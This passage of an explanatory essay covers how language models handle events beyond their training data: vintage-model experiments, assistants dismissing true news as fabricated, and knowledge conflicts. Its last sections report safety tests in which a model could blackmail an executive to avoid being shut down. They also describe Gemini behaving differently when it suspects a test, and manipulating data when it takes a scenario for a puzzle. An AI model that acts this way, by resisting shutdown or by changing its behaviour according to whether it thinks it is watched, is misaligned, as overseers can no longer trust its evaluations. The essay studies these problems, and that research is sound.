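A reader of the 2023 post objected to the independence assumption for another reason. A judge who can assess ordinary research proposals may misjudge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation, and that failure doesn't behave like random noise. Replying to other comments, the post's writers granted that independence is a strong assumption. They kept it because they found it more interesting to show that selection can fail even when error and value are independent.

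Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and also used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings raised the score from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, but the chat model gave the resulting string a probability of about e^−1340. Extreme scores therefore required very improbable strings, as they would with light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

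Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true quality eventually falls as a model optimises harder against a small reward model. If the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, harder selection would be expected to always improve quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality, so we can't tell from their tests of the tails whether outputs with extreme scores are good.

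## Models trained only on text from before an event

You can check a model's advice on getting a high score in a game by playing the game, but nobody can rerun a war or a pandemic to check a model's account of one. If the model's training text ends before a real event, though, you can compare its output with the historical record. A *vintage language model* is one trained only on text from before a chosen date. These models, along with an older one whose training text happened to end early enough, offer the most direct test of whether a language model can simulate something it has no data on.

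### Anticipating an event and continuing from it

Such a test can measure two different things. Let E be a description of the event and A the text that people wrote about it afterwards. If q is the model's learned distribution, the surprisal of the whole document splits into two terms:

−log2 q(E and A) = −log2 q(E) − log2 q(A|E)

The term −log2 q(E) is the surprisal of the event, and −log2 q(A|E) measures how well the model, given the event in its prompt, predicts what followed.

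In an invented example, two models, X and Y, are trained on text up to 1913 and then given a report that a European war has begun. The report has a surprisal of 60 bits for X and 30 bits for Y. The next sentence says that the government has taken control of the railways, and X gives it a probability of 1/2 while Y gives it 1/64. X was much worse at anticipating the war, but it is the better simulator of what follows. A score for the whole document would still favour Y, because its total surprisal is 36 bits and X's is 61.

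A simulation depends only on q(A|E), but most published measurements of vintage models concern q(E), probably because it is much easier to measure.

### Pandemic news from a model that predates the pandemic

Hamilton (2023), in *Counterfactual Thinking*, reprints an experiment that does examine the continuation, "The COVID That Wasn't", co-written with Andrew Piper. Hamilton and Piper used the medium-sized version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose training text dates from about 2017. They first *fine-tuned* it, which means training it further on a narrower collection, here 1,368 articles from the website of the Canadian broadcaster CBC, each laid out as title, description and text.

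They then took 5,082 articles that CBC published about the new virus between January and May 2020, and had the model write the text of each one from its title and description. One version of the prompt contained nothing else. Another added a description of the disease that the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) published in May 2020, and a third added the CDC's description from around the date of the article.

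The fixed layout dealt with the problem in the Moon example because, after more than a thousand CBC articles in this format, a strange headline was still much more likely to be news than fiction. A post-trained assistant, by contrast, may dismiss true news as invented.

To test how closely the model imitated CBC on ordinary subjects, Hamilton and Piper also gave it 5,077 titles and descriptions from 2010 to 2019. A program scored the sentiment of each real and simulated article from −1 to 1. The two sets of scores differed by only 0.06 standard deviations on average and had a correlation of 0.57.

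For the pandemic articles, the correlation fell to 0.28. The simulated articles were also more negative than the real ones, by 0.12 standard deviations with only the title and description and by 0.28 with the dated CDC text. If the scores are normally distributed, a gap of 0.28 means a random simulated article is more negative than a random real one about 58% of the time. The largest reported gap was 0.63 standard deviations, because the simulated articles with the dated CDC text named countries, cities and other political territories less often.

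The simulated and CBC articles also used different emotionally loaded words. "Flu" was by far the most distinctive in the simulated articles, followed by "strain" and "infected", while CBC's most distinctive words included "crisis", "cancelled" and "isolation". Hamilton and Piper conclude that the model treated COVID-19 as a flu, and that this probably explains most of the differences.

They attribute the difference in sentiment to CBC, whose coverage became more positive from March onwards. This fits a known tendency of news media to support their governments in a crisis. The model was trained only on text from before the pandemic, so its articles could show how CBC might have reported the pandemic without that tendency.

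This reading depends on the model simulating a pandemic accurately enough to reveal bias in the real coverage. The control doesn't establish that, because it only shows that the model imitates CBC well on subjects its training text covers. If the model wrote about a bad flu season because its training text described many of them, its articles would be more medical and gloomier than CBC's even if CBC had reported perfectly. Lockdowns, cancelled events and relief payments were a large part of the real story, and a flu season has few of them.

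Giving the model more information about the event, by adding the CDC text, generally made its articles less like CBC's real coverage. The text described the disease, but the model lacked information about how a society would respond to it.

None of the measures tested factual accuracy. One simulated article placed the outbreak in "southern China's Hebei Province", but Hebei is in the north and the outbreak began in Hubei. Another described COVID-19 as a coronavirus that had ravaged South Asia over the last 30 years, and quoted a health minister who doesn't exist. So the experiment measures how well the simulated articles match the tone and vocabulary of the record, not how often the simulated events resemble the real ones.

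The fine-tuning also complicates the result. The CBC articles ran from 2007 to 2020, so a few may have mentioned the virus. The average training loss ended at 0.10 per token, far lower than any model achieves on new prose, so GPT-2 had probably almost memorised the 1,368 articles. This makes it harder to tell how much of its output came from its original training.

### How improbable later events look

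In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (April 2026) presented a much larger model built for this kind of question. The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers calculated its surprisal, in bits per byte of text (a byte is roughly one letter), for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. The surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

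Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did the same for their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a training cutoff of 1913. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. In each prompt, they asked the model what it thought of an event, then gave the event's description and year. They scored only the description and year, so this too measures q(E).

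| Model | Training cutoff | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

Llama 3.1, a modern model from Meta, had roughly flat surprisal across the three centuries, which suggests that the later descriptions aren't simply harder to predict. Only 38 of the events came after its cutoff, so the last figure in its row is weak evidence.

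Under TypewriterLM, a 100-byte description of an event after 1913 takes about 37 more bits to encode than an equally long description of an earlier event, which makes it about 130 billion times less probable. A description of a moon landing can be improbable because people rarely imagined one, or because it contains names and technical terms that didn't exist yet, so this ratio is not an estimate of how unlikely the event itself seemed.

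Vocabulary alone can make later text much less probable to a model trained only on earlier text. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared how well they predicted words from that period and later words in matching sentences. The largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode the later words. An eight-byte word that appeared after 1918 therefore takes about 25 extra bits, whatever the sentence is about. Modern Polish models, including one about the same size as Kocur's middle model, didn't show this gap.

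### What rising surprisal measures

A study of classical Chinese gives the best evidence about where the rise comes from. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840, then tested it on the annals of the Qing dynasty, a year-by-year record of events from 1645 to 1911 that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. Because one group of historians wrote about the whole period in a similar style, the language changes less across the annals than it does between Wikipedia entries on 1750 and 1990.

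Liu divided the model's surprisal by that of a modern model on the same text. This ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, so it rose by a factor of 1.38. For modern general-purpose models, the ratio changed by a factor of between 0.99 and 1.01.

A rise in surprisal with the year of the event doesn't show that a model's knowledge stops at a particular date. The factor was also above 1 for models trained mostly on old texts with no cutoff at 1840. It was 1.09 for a model whose training collection included the annals and 1.20 for one trained partly on an eighteenth-century imperial library.

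Liu then trained three smaller models of 294 million parameters each on different collections. The factor was 1.33 for the model trained on the 1840 collection, but only 1.16 for a model trained on the same collection plus 2.7% more text, mostly court records of later reigns. The two models' surprisals agreed to within 2% for events up to the 1810s and diverged from the 1820s, where the added records begin.

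The annals draw heavily on such court records. In the 1840 collection, the records stop in 1820, and the surprisal of Lüshi-1840 also begins to climb well before 1840. So the test mostly measures how much of the test text's source material was in the model's training data. The model could assign a low probability to an event in 1830 simply because its collection has no court record for that year, even if any observer in 1829 would have expected the event.

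The same applies to the curves for talkie and TypewriterLM. They show that later events are less familiar to these models, but not whether this is because people failed to foresee the events or because the models never read the relevant words and sources. They also don't show what the models would write if told about the event.

### Leaked text, and a test that penalises good inference

If text from after the cutoff gets into the training data, a model can appear to simulate an event that the data already describes. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The current version also has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had trained a classifier to remove documents with anachronisms, but it missed some.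 Likely sources of the later text include documents catalogued under the wrong date and old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks to a filter that dated each volume by the year its journal or series began. A series on American mineral resources started in 1882, so its later volumes passed the filter, and they included information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. An earlier version of the model could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because it had trained on later volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

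Liu's first attempt failed in a similar way. Liu dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, so the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, was mistaken for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The problem didn't show in surprisal on the annals, but it appeared when the model was given a list of Qing reign names ending with the reign of 1821 to 1850. The model ranked the first character of the next reign's name as the most probable continuation. After Liu rebuilt the collection, that character ranked 203rd.

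To look for leaks more systematically, Luo and colleagues described each of 1,744 events to a model and asked it to explain and date the event. Google's Gemini judged the answers. Under the looser of two standards, an answer passed if it added any correct, specific information to the description, such as an outcome or a participant. The chat version of talkie passed for 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The better version of TypewriterLM passed for 20.3% and 0.6%.

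The test counts every correct answer about a later event as a leak. But the prompt supplies the event, and the judge looks for true statements about what happened around it, so the test would also penalise a model that correctly worked out the consequences of a war from its description. The results therefore set an upper limit on how often these models inferred correct details of unseen events. For talkie, the limit is about 9 events out of 1,025, and some or all of those could be leaks.

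That is a poor result for simulation, but the question was a hard test because it asks for an explanation of a known event, as an encyclopedia might give, rather than a forecast. The judge also rejected vague answers, so a model that wrote that a new epidemic would close schools somewhere might have received no credit. The test shows that the models did not often get specifics right, but it doesn't show whether they get the general course of events right.

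The test can also miss real leaks. Under the stricter standard, which also required the correct year, talkie passed for none of the events after its cutoff, although its developers had found that it could describe several of them.

### Recognising a good text and writing one

A model can also do well at scoring texts it is given and badly at writing its own. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities with a benchmark of 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each prompt specifies a context, such as a history of education in India published in 1922 by an Indian nationalist physician, and then asks a question or leaves a gap to fill.

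One way to score a model is to compare the probability it gives the real answer with those it gives wrong or anachronistic ones. The model talkie scored highest on this measure. On questions that require a short passage in a particular style or voice, it gave the real answer a higher probability than the alternatives 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a model with the same architecture that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text.

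The ranking changed when the models wrote their own answers and other models judged them. On the same kind of question, the chat version of talkie scored 32.9 on a scale where real passages from the period average about 90. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 26.0, and the more recent GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. On filling gaps in a text, talkie scored 6.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0.

The two results are consistent, because a model can choose the right answer just by giving it a higher probability than the others. Suppose a model gives the real answer a probability of 10^−40 and each of five wrong answers 10^−45. It chooses correctly by a wide margin, but when it writes its own answer, it will almost always write something else, which could be much worse. In talkie's case, part of the gap probably also comes from its limited ability to follow instructions.

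Chronologic tests the period that talkie was trained on, so it measures the continuation but doesn't involve an unseen event. Its results still make it less likely that talkie would write reliable continuations after an unseen event, because the model already struggles to write convincingly about events and attitudes that fill its training text. GPT-6 Astra can't replace talkie in a test with an unseen event, because it has read what happened after 1930. Underwood and colleagues suggest that hindsight may even help a model imitate the past, by letting it reflect on how the period differs from the present.

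The benchmark also shows that a training cutoff doesn't tie a model to a single period. When a prompt specified a date, the chat version of talkie answered in a style that was on average about 13 years too modern. A model trained on a century of text has learned from many decades, and the prompt has to select one.

### Continuing the past

This may explain some of talkie's odder answers about the future. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie describes a 2026 in which a billion people live in Europe, railways cross the continent, and steamships link London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five days in 1930, so this isn't an extrapolation from the model's cutoff. It reads like a nineteenth-century writer's vision of the future, and talkie had probably learned that texts about the future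 look roughly like that.

In response to a question about a second world war, talkie produced text calling one unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also produced a warning of hostility between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy took part in the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941. The warning may reflect newspaper coverage from 1930, but it is weak evidence of foresight because some text about the war had leaked into the training data.

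The question about 2026 gave talkie only a date, and the one about war requested a forecast. Neither supplied an event to condition on, so the answers are closer to q(E) than to q(A|E) and show what talkie predicts by default. To test how well it can simulate the war, you would give it the first report of the invasion of Poland and see what it writes next.

### Python for a model from 1930

talkie did better at something that nobody in 1930 could have described. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models a standard set of programming problems in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991, with a few working programs in the prompt as examples. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet:

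new position = (old position + 5) mod 26

The model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the first function and changed the plus to a minus, which is correct.

The scoring was generous: a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem would therefore solve it with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The vintage models still did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. Misdated documents are unlikely to have taught them much Python.

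This success differs from the failures in where the connection between the condition and the answer comes from. In the cipher problem, the prompt showed the syntax and the operation that the model had to reverse, and the fact that subtraction undoes addition is in old arithmetic books. The task therefore required talkie to recombine two known parts, which it had either just read or learned well.

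In the pandemic experiment, the prompt didn't contain that connection and the training text had no close parallel, so GPT-2 fell back on flu.

An example from Liu lies between the two. Asked to complete a sentence about the "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term for a train, Lüshi-1840 wrote that it was so named because it has the force of fire. This answer is sensible, but all of it comes from the name, and it leaves out rails, passengers and speed, which a reader would need to learn how trains changed a country. The contaminated earlier model wrote that the carriage was "what is now called a train".

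By this account, examples help to the extent that they show how one thing leads to another. A user who wants to simulate an unprecedented epidemic might therefore gain more from reports of how several cities reacted than from a longer description of the virus. None of these studies tested this, and the Python result involves rules that always hold, whereas a city's reaction to an epidemic depends on many other factors.

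### A more direct test

Researchers could run a better experiment with existing models. They would give a vintage model the first news report of an event after its cutoff, calculate its surprisal for the real reports of the following weeks, and then repeat the calculation without the first report. The difference shows how much being told about the event improves the model's predictions. Neither calculation includes the surprisal of the first report.

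One control, based on Liu's pairs of models, would be to train a second model on the same text plus the records of the following decade, leaving out the event and its consequences. If both models gain little, the problem is probably the event. If the second gains much more, new vocabulary and unfamiliar sources probably limited the first. Researchers would still need to read what the models write, since Chronologic shows that a good score on real text doesn't guarantee good writing.

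## True news that a model takes for fiction

A base model given news from after its training cutoff continues the text. Post-trained assistants, which most people use, sometimes reply that the news is false.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released its Gemini 3 model, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. The model, whose training text ended in 2024, replied that he was trying to trick it. According to BusinessGhana, he showed it news articles, images and Google search results. It called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. It accepted the date and apologised.

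The headlines were the same both times, but at first they came from the user and later from the search tool.

Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an outdated *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, but the released model behaved similarly. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case in which the writer of a newsletter about AI asked the model to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, which Google shows to users in summarised form, the model still treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as an invention, but it carried on editing.

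Access to search did not always help. In February 2026, another user published excerpts of Gemini 3's reasoning about ordinary questions it had answered using search. When asked who led the US Department of War, it gave the right name, but its reasoning described the search results as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". In other cases, it suggested that the results were simulated, the clock was wrong or someone was testing it. The user found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so anyone who read only those would have missed the problem.

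### Other models, other denials

Other assistants have denied true news too. Within hours of the United States capturing the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search assistant, suggested that such claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant got it right.

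*Wired* blamed the training cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. But CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the raid, by searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the software that decides when to search. The failure to search explains why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it denied the event instead of saying it had no information.

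The denials can also continue after a user supplies evidence. Coleman (2026) describes a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot four months after the raid in *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, a post on a Microsoft support forum. He gave Copilot links and screenshots from the *New York Times* and the Defense Department, and it replied that the sites were not real. When he passed on an account from Claude, Copilot called it fictional or hallucinated content that looked like news. This is one user's report, and nobody outside Microsoft can tell which model or settings produced the replies.

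*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) found the same mistakes in a system built to detect fake news. One model labelled a real video of a construction accident as fake on the grounds that the injury was "highly improbable". Another, which could search for evidence, treated finding none as proof that an event hadn't happened.

None of these cases shows how common the problem is. The closest measurements come from fact-checking tests, which don't isolate it. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.07% on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% on recent ones, but that drop combines true claims the model rejected with false ones it accepted. *CAAFC* (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 retrieved evidence on claims published after the model's release. Llama correctly identified about 92% of 182 false claims and 6 of 8 true ones, so the evidence helped,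 but eight true claims are far too few to estimate how often a model rejects true news.

### The odds of fiction against fact

The odds form of Bayes' rule can reproduce this behaviour without assuming that anything is broken. Suppose a model gives an event a prior probability of 10^−5, and gives the hypothesis "this is fiction or a test" a prior of 10^−2. Suppose also that fiction or a test would produce the user's document one tenth as readily as the real event would. The odds of fiction against fact are then

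(10^−2 / 10^−5) × (1/10) = 100 to 1

If the user adds a confirmation that is ten times as likely when the event is real, the odds against the event fall to 10 to 1. A second, independent confirmation of the same strength makes them even.

But anyone who stages a scenario can also fake the confirmations. If a staged scenario contains a matching screenshot 80% as often as a real conversation does, each screenshot divides the odds by only 1.25. Two screenshots would lower odds of 100 to 1 to 64 to 1, and ten would lower them to about 11 to 1. Karpathy's articles and images were this kind of evidence, since a user trying to fool the model could have made all of them.

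A search tool gives better evidence because the user doesn't control it, but someone who builds a complete test environment does. The 100 parts for fiction can therefore be split into 99 parts for a user with forged documents and 1 part for a fully staged session with fake search results, against 1 part for the real event. If the search results are a thousand times as likely when the event is real as when the user is lying, the 99 parts shrink to about 0.1. The staged session and the real event keep 1 part each, or about 48% each, and more searching can't distinguish them. This fits both Gemini 3 stories. Search ended the argument with Karpathy, whom the model suspected only of forgery, but it didn't help when the model reasoned that the search results themselves were simulated.

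The same rule determines how strongly a failed search counts against an event. If a search would find a real event 95% of the time, finding nothing multiplies the odds against the event by 20. Within an hour of the event, the search might find it only half the time, so the factor is 2. If the search tool is off, the factor is 1, so the odds don't change.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful. The first is the factor of one tenth, because a novelist or hoaxer can choose from a huge number of events. If 10,000 events were equally tempting, fiction would produce a report of this particular one only 1/10,000 as readily as the event itself would, and the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of fact. A factor near one tenth suits only events that people would think to invent, such as a world leader's capture. A dull and specific detail, like the delay of a particular video game, should be strong evidence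 that a report is true.

Second, the tiny prior can't be right for a date. Training text contains almost no genuine documents from after the cutoff, so any documents in it with later dates are mostly fiction, forecasts and errors. But people can only use a model after its training text has been collected, so nearly every conversation takes place after the cutoff. If "it is now later than my training text" has a prior of 0.99 and fiction has 0.01, multiplying the odds of fiction by the same factor of one tenth gives odds of 990 to 1 for fact. A model that takes its prior from its training text, instead of from its own situation, will therefore treat the correct date as almost impossible.

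Some models also misreport where their training text ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests this by looking for the point at which a model's knowledge of events drops off. For xAI's Grok-4, the result agreed with the company's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave November 2023. By that date, a year of events covered in its training text would lie in the future.

### Newspapers dated after 2022

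Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues had earlier tested whether a model would treat text dated in the future as genuine, in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They asked text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to say whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often judged an article inauthentic when the date was after 2022, even if it had accepted the same article with an earlier date, and even if nothing else in the text pointed to a particular year.

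But the pattern was irregular. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report that Democrats had succeeded in midterm elections in odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July.

This is hard to reconcile with a careful calculation of odds. A reasoner that compared the date with the content would doubt July snow in any year, and would doubt 2100 at least as much as 2050. The model seems to have learned a rough association between late dates and invented text. Hubinger and colleagues "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They also noticed that it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present, even when they told it to write from a future date.

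They suggest adding observations that fiction would be unlikely to contain. For a document that might be an April Fools' joke, you could show the model the same page on several days, none of them 1 April, along with technical analysis of the document from other sources. They also suggest marking every training document with its true date and web address, so that a user can state a future date in the same format. A format helps only if false entries are rare in it, so they want developers to keep the dates and addresses as accurate as possible during training.

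### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

Rejecting true news is one outcome of a *knowledge conflict*, in which the text in a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. The opposite outcome, accepting a false document, has received much more study.

In *ClashEval*, the best-known measurement from the 2024 generation of models, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and paired each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and tested six models.

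The six models were much more likely to accept a false document than to reject a true one. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time, Claude Opus 31%, and the other four models between 40% and 63%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, five of the six models followed the document at least 84% of the time, and Llama-3 did so 79% of the time.

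Two further results match the odds form. Models adopted the altered answer less often the further it was from the true one, and they gave up their original answer less often the more probability they gave it. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg and the correct one was 30 mg. When the document gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg.

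However, these models rejected a document because its content was implausible, not because they suspected a test. The altered documents also contradicted facts that the models might know, while news from after the cutoff is missing from what they know but mostly doesn't contradict it.

The task matters as well. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn tables of facts, some true, some altered and some fictional, into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. They expected more mistakes with implausible data, but the altered facts lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also found that a poorly chosen judge model would have exaggerated the effect. A model can put a statement into words without judging whether it is true, which is presumably why Gemini 3 could edit a newsletter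 that it had labelled fiction.

When a question does depend on the truth, a model may follow either the document or its memory. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) lists earlier findings that the choice depends on how prominent the subject is in the training data and how confidently the document states its claim. The network doesn't seem to have a simple mechanism for this choice. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who looked for components that favour the document and components that favour memory, and found that they can swap roles when the size of the conflict changes slightly.

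Many methods for handling these conflicts build in a fixed preference, usually for the document. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) instead attaches a confidence to each fact the model states and makes trust in the document an explicit prior. This implements the odds form in software and lets a developer see and change the prior, which nobody had chosen in the Gemini 3 case.

### Did the text or the later training cause it?

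The explanation so far relies on what a model would learn from text. But every model that denied true news in these reports was post-trained, and post-training could also explain the denials in at least two ways. Developers train assistants to resist manipulation, and a user who insists on a strange claim and keeps producing documents looks like a manipulator. Developers also train models on huge numbers of staged tasks, which could teach a model that most of what it sees is staged.

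The two causes change different parts of the odds form. If training on staged tasks raises the prior of "this is a test" from 10^−2 to 1/2, the starting odds in the example rise from 100:1 to 5,000:1, and each confirmation still divides them by 10. If training against manipulation makes each confirmation divide the odds by 2 instead of 10, the starting odds stay at 100:1, but two confirmations lower them only to 25:1.

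This suggests an experiment. Give a model the same improbable report with zero, one, two or more independent confirmations, and estimate the odds each time. On a logarithmic scale, the points should form a line:

log10(odds of fiction) = a − b × (number of confirmations)

The worked example has a = 2 and b = 1. Training on staged tasks would raise a, while training against manipulation would lower b. The important comparison is between a base model and the post-trained model made from it, since they share their training text. If both show the same line, the text is the cause. To measure the odds, a researcher could adapt a method from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026). Sutradhar and Roger asked whether the person, place or thing a name referred to was real or fictional, began the answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as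 the next word.

Nobody seems to have run this comparison on news from after the cutoff, so the evidence is indirect. Hubinger and colleagues found doubts about future dates in a model from 2022, before developers trained models on staged tasks at today's scale. That supports the text as a cause of the doubts, though their model had also received some post-training. But the GPT-2 model in the pandemic experiment wrote up headlines about an unknown virus as ordinary news once its prompts had the layout of a news site, so a lack of data doesn't produce disbelief by itself.

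Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment shows that later training can make a model much more likely to accept a false claim stated in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small chat model, on documents that each treated some false fact as true, with that fact stated in a labelled slot of the prompt. They then put new false facts in the slot and asked the model about them. The *belief rate*, the share of answers that rely on the fact without naming the prompt as its source, was 0.09 before this training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

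The original model often went along with a fact while pointing out that it came from the prompt, so the low starting figure doesn't mean that it rejected 91% of the claims. But words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more in a reading of its internal state when the fact was false, and the training removed most of this signal. Even the trained model cited the prompt as its source more often for facts dated after its cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that it didn't know about the events, so it attributed them to the context. Copilot and Gemini 3 also lacked knowledge of events, but they responded with accusations of forgery.

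The evidence seems to favour a mixed explanation. Training text can make a model doubt anything dated after its cutoff, but post-training is the more likely reason that the doubt persists despite good evidence and takes the form "this is a test". A difference between the base and post-trained versions of Gemini 3 would confirm this, but only Google can check.

### Safety tests that use improbable scenarios

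Safety researchers often test a model by placing it in an invented situation where it could do harm, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. If the model treats the situation as staged, its behaviour may not show what it would do in a real one. In one widely used scenario, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that an executive will erase it within seven minutes. The executive is having an affair, no other employee can get into the server room where he is, and the chief executive is on a flight and can't be reached.

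If each of these four details is ten times as common in staged scenarios as in real offices, together they multiply the odds of staging by 10,000. A model that initially assigned staging a 1% probability would then put the odds at about 100 to 1 in favor of it.

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* shows that suspicion doesn't always make a model behave better, so the misbehaviour seen in a test is not necessarily a lower limit. The researchers ran Gemini through three sets of scenarios, including the blackmail one, and had another model read its reasoning and sort the runs by what Gemini took the situation to be. When Gemini reasoned that it was in a trap or a safety test, it acted unethically less often than usual. When it took the situation for a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences, it did so more often. In one run, it recognised "a classic AI ethics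 test" and manipulated the data anyway, calling the task an incredibly clever puzzle.

The researchers stress that they have no direct evidence that the interpretation caused the behaviour. They also counted only suspicions stated openly in the reasoning, so they would have missed any left unstated. In a small independent study, *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, Reinthal similarly concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's awareness of being tested made the results an unreliable guide to its behaviour in real use.

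A single rate of misbehaviour can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Take two invented models:

| How the model reads the scenario | Model A: share of runs | Model A: misbehaves | Model B: share of runs | Model B: misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 50% | 60% | 0% | – |
| Safety test | 30% | 10% | 80% | 1% |
| Real | 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| **All runs** | | **34%** | | **4.8%** |

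Model A looks seven times worse than model B, but it misbehaves a quarter as often when each model takes the situation as real. Model A could still misbehave in real use, though. Google DeepMind points out that a model that treats a test as a puzzle to solve might do the same with a real situation that looks like a puzzle.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic, and researchers now measure realism in several ways. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute took summaries of real coding tasks from its staff's use of Claude and ran them in the test environment. Comparing these runs with the original sessions shows how much suspicion the environment causes, and comparing them with the sabotage scenarios shows how much more the scenarios cause.

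*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) builds its audits by continuing real sessions. A judge then sees one audit and one real session and must pick the real one. A third of the real sessions contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't use misbehaviour as a clue.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero. Because both changed at once, the result doesn't show whether the unrealistic environments or the nudges caused the earlier sabotage.

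Realism works best for ordinary situations, but the situations that most worry safety researchers are rare by nature. Google DeepMind's researchers found it very hard to get surprising behaviour from a model without some drama in the scenario. A real emergency would also contain drama, so a model that treats drama as a sign of staging could mistake it for a game or a test.

Instead of improving the scenario, developers can change what the model finds believable, as Sutradhar and Roger's training aimed to do. Their first attempts to use this training in safety audits gave negative results because the small model they studied often already acted as if it believed the stories in ordinary test prompts. A better test would use larger models, which are more likely to see through a story, or training that makes the improbable event more common in the data.

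## Asking for a solution to AI alignment that nobody has written

Some safety researchers have proposed doing research by describing a world in which people have solved a problem, having the model continue with what those people wrote, and copying the solution. They mostly have in mind *AI alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Nobody has solved it, so no training text contains the answer.

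### A textbook from the year 4000

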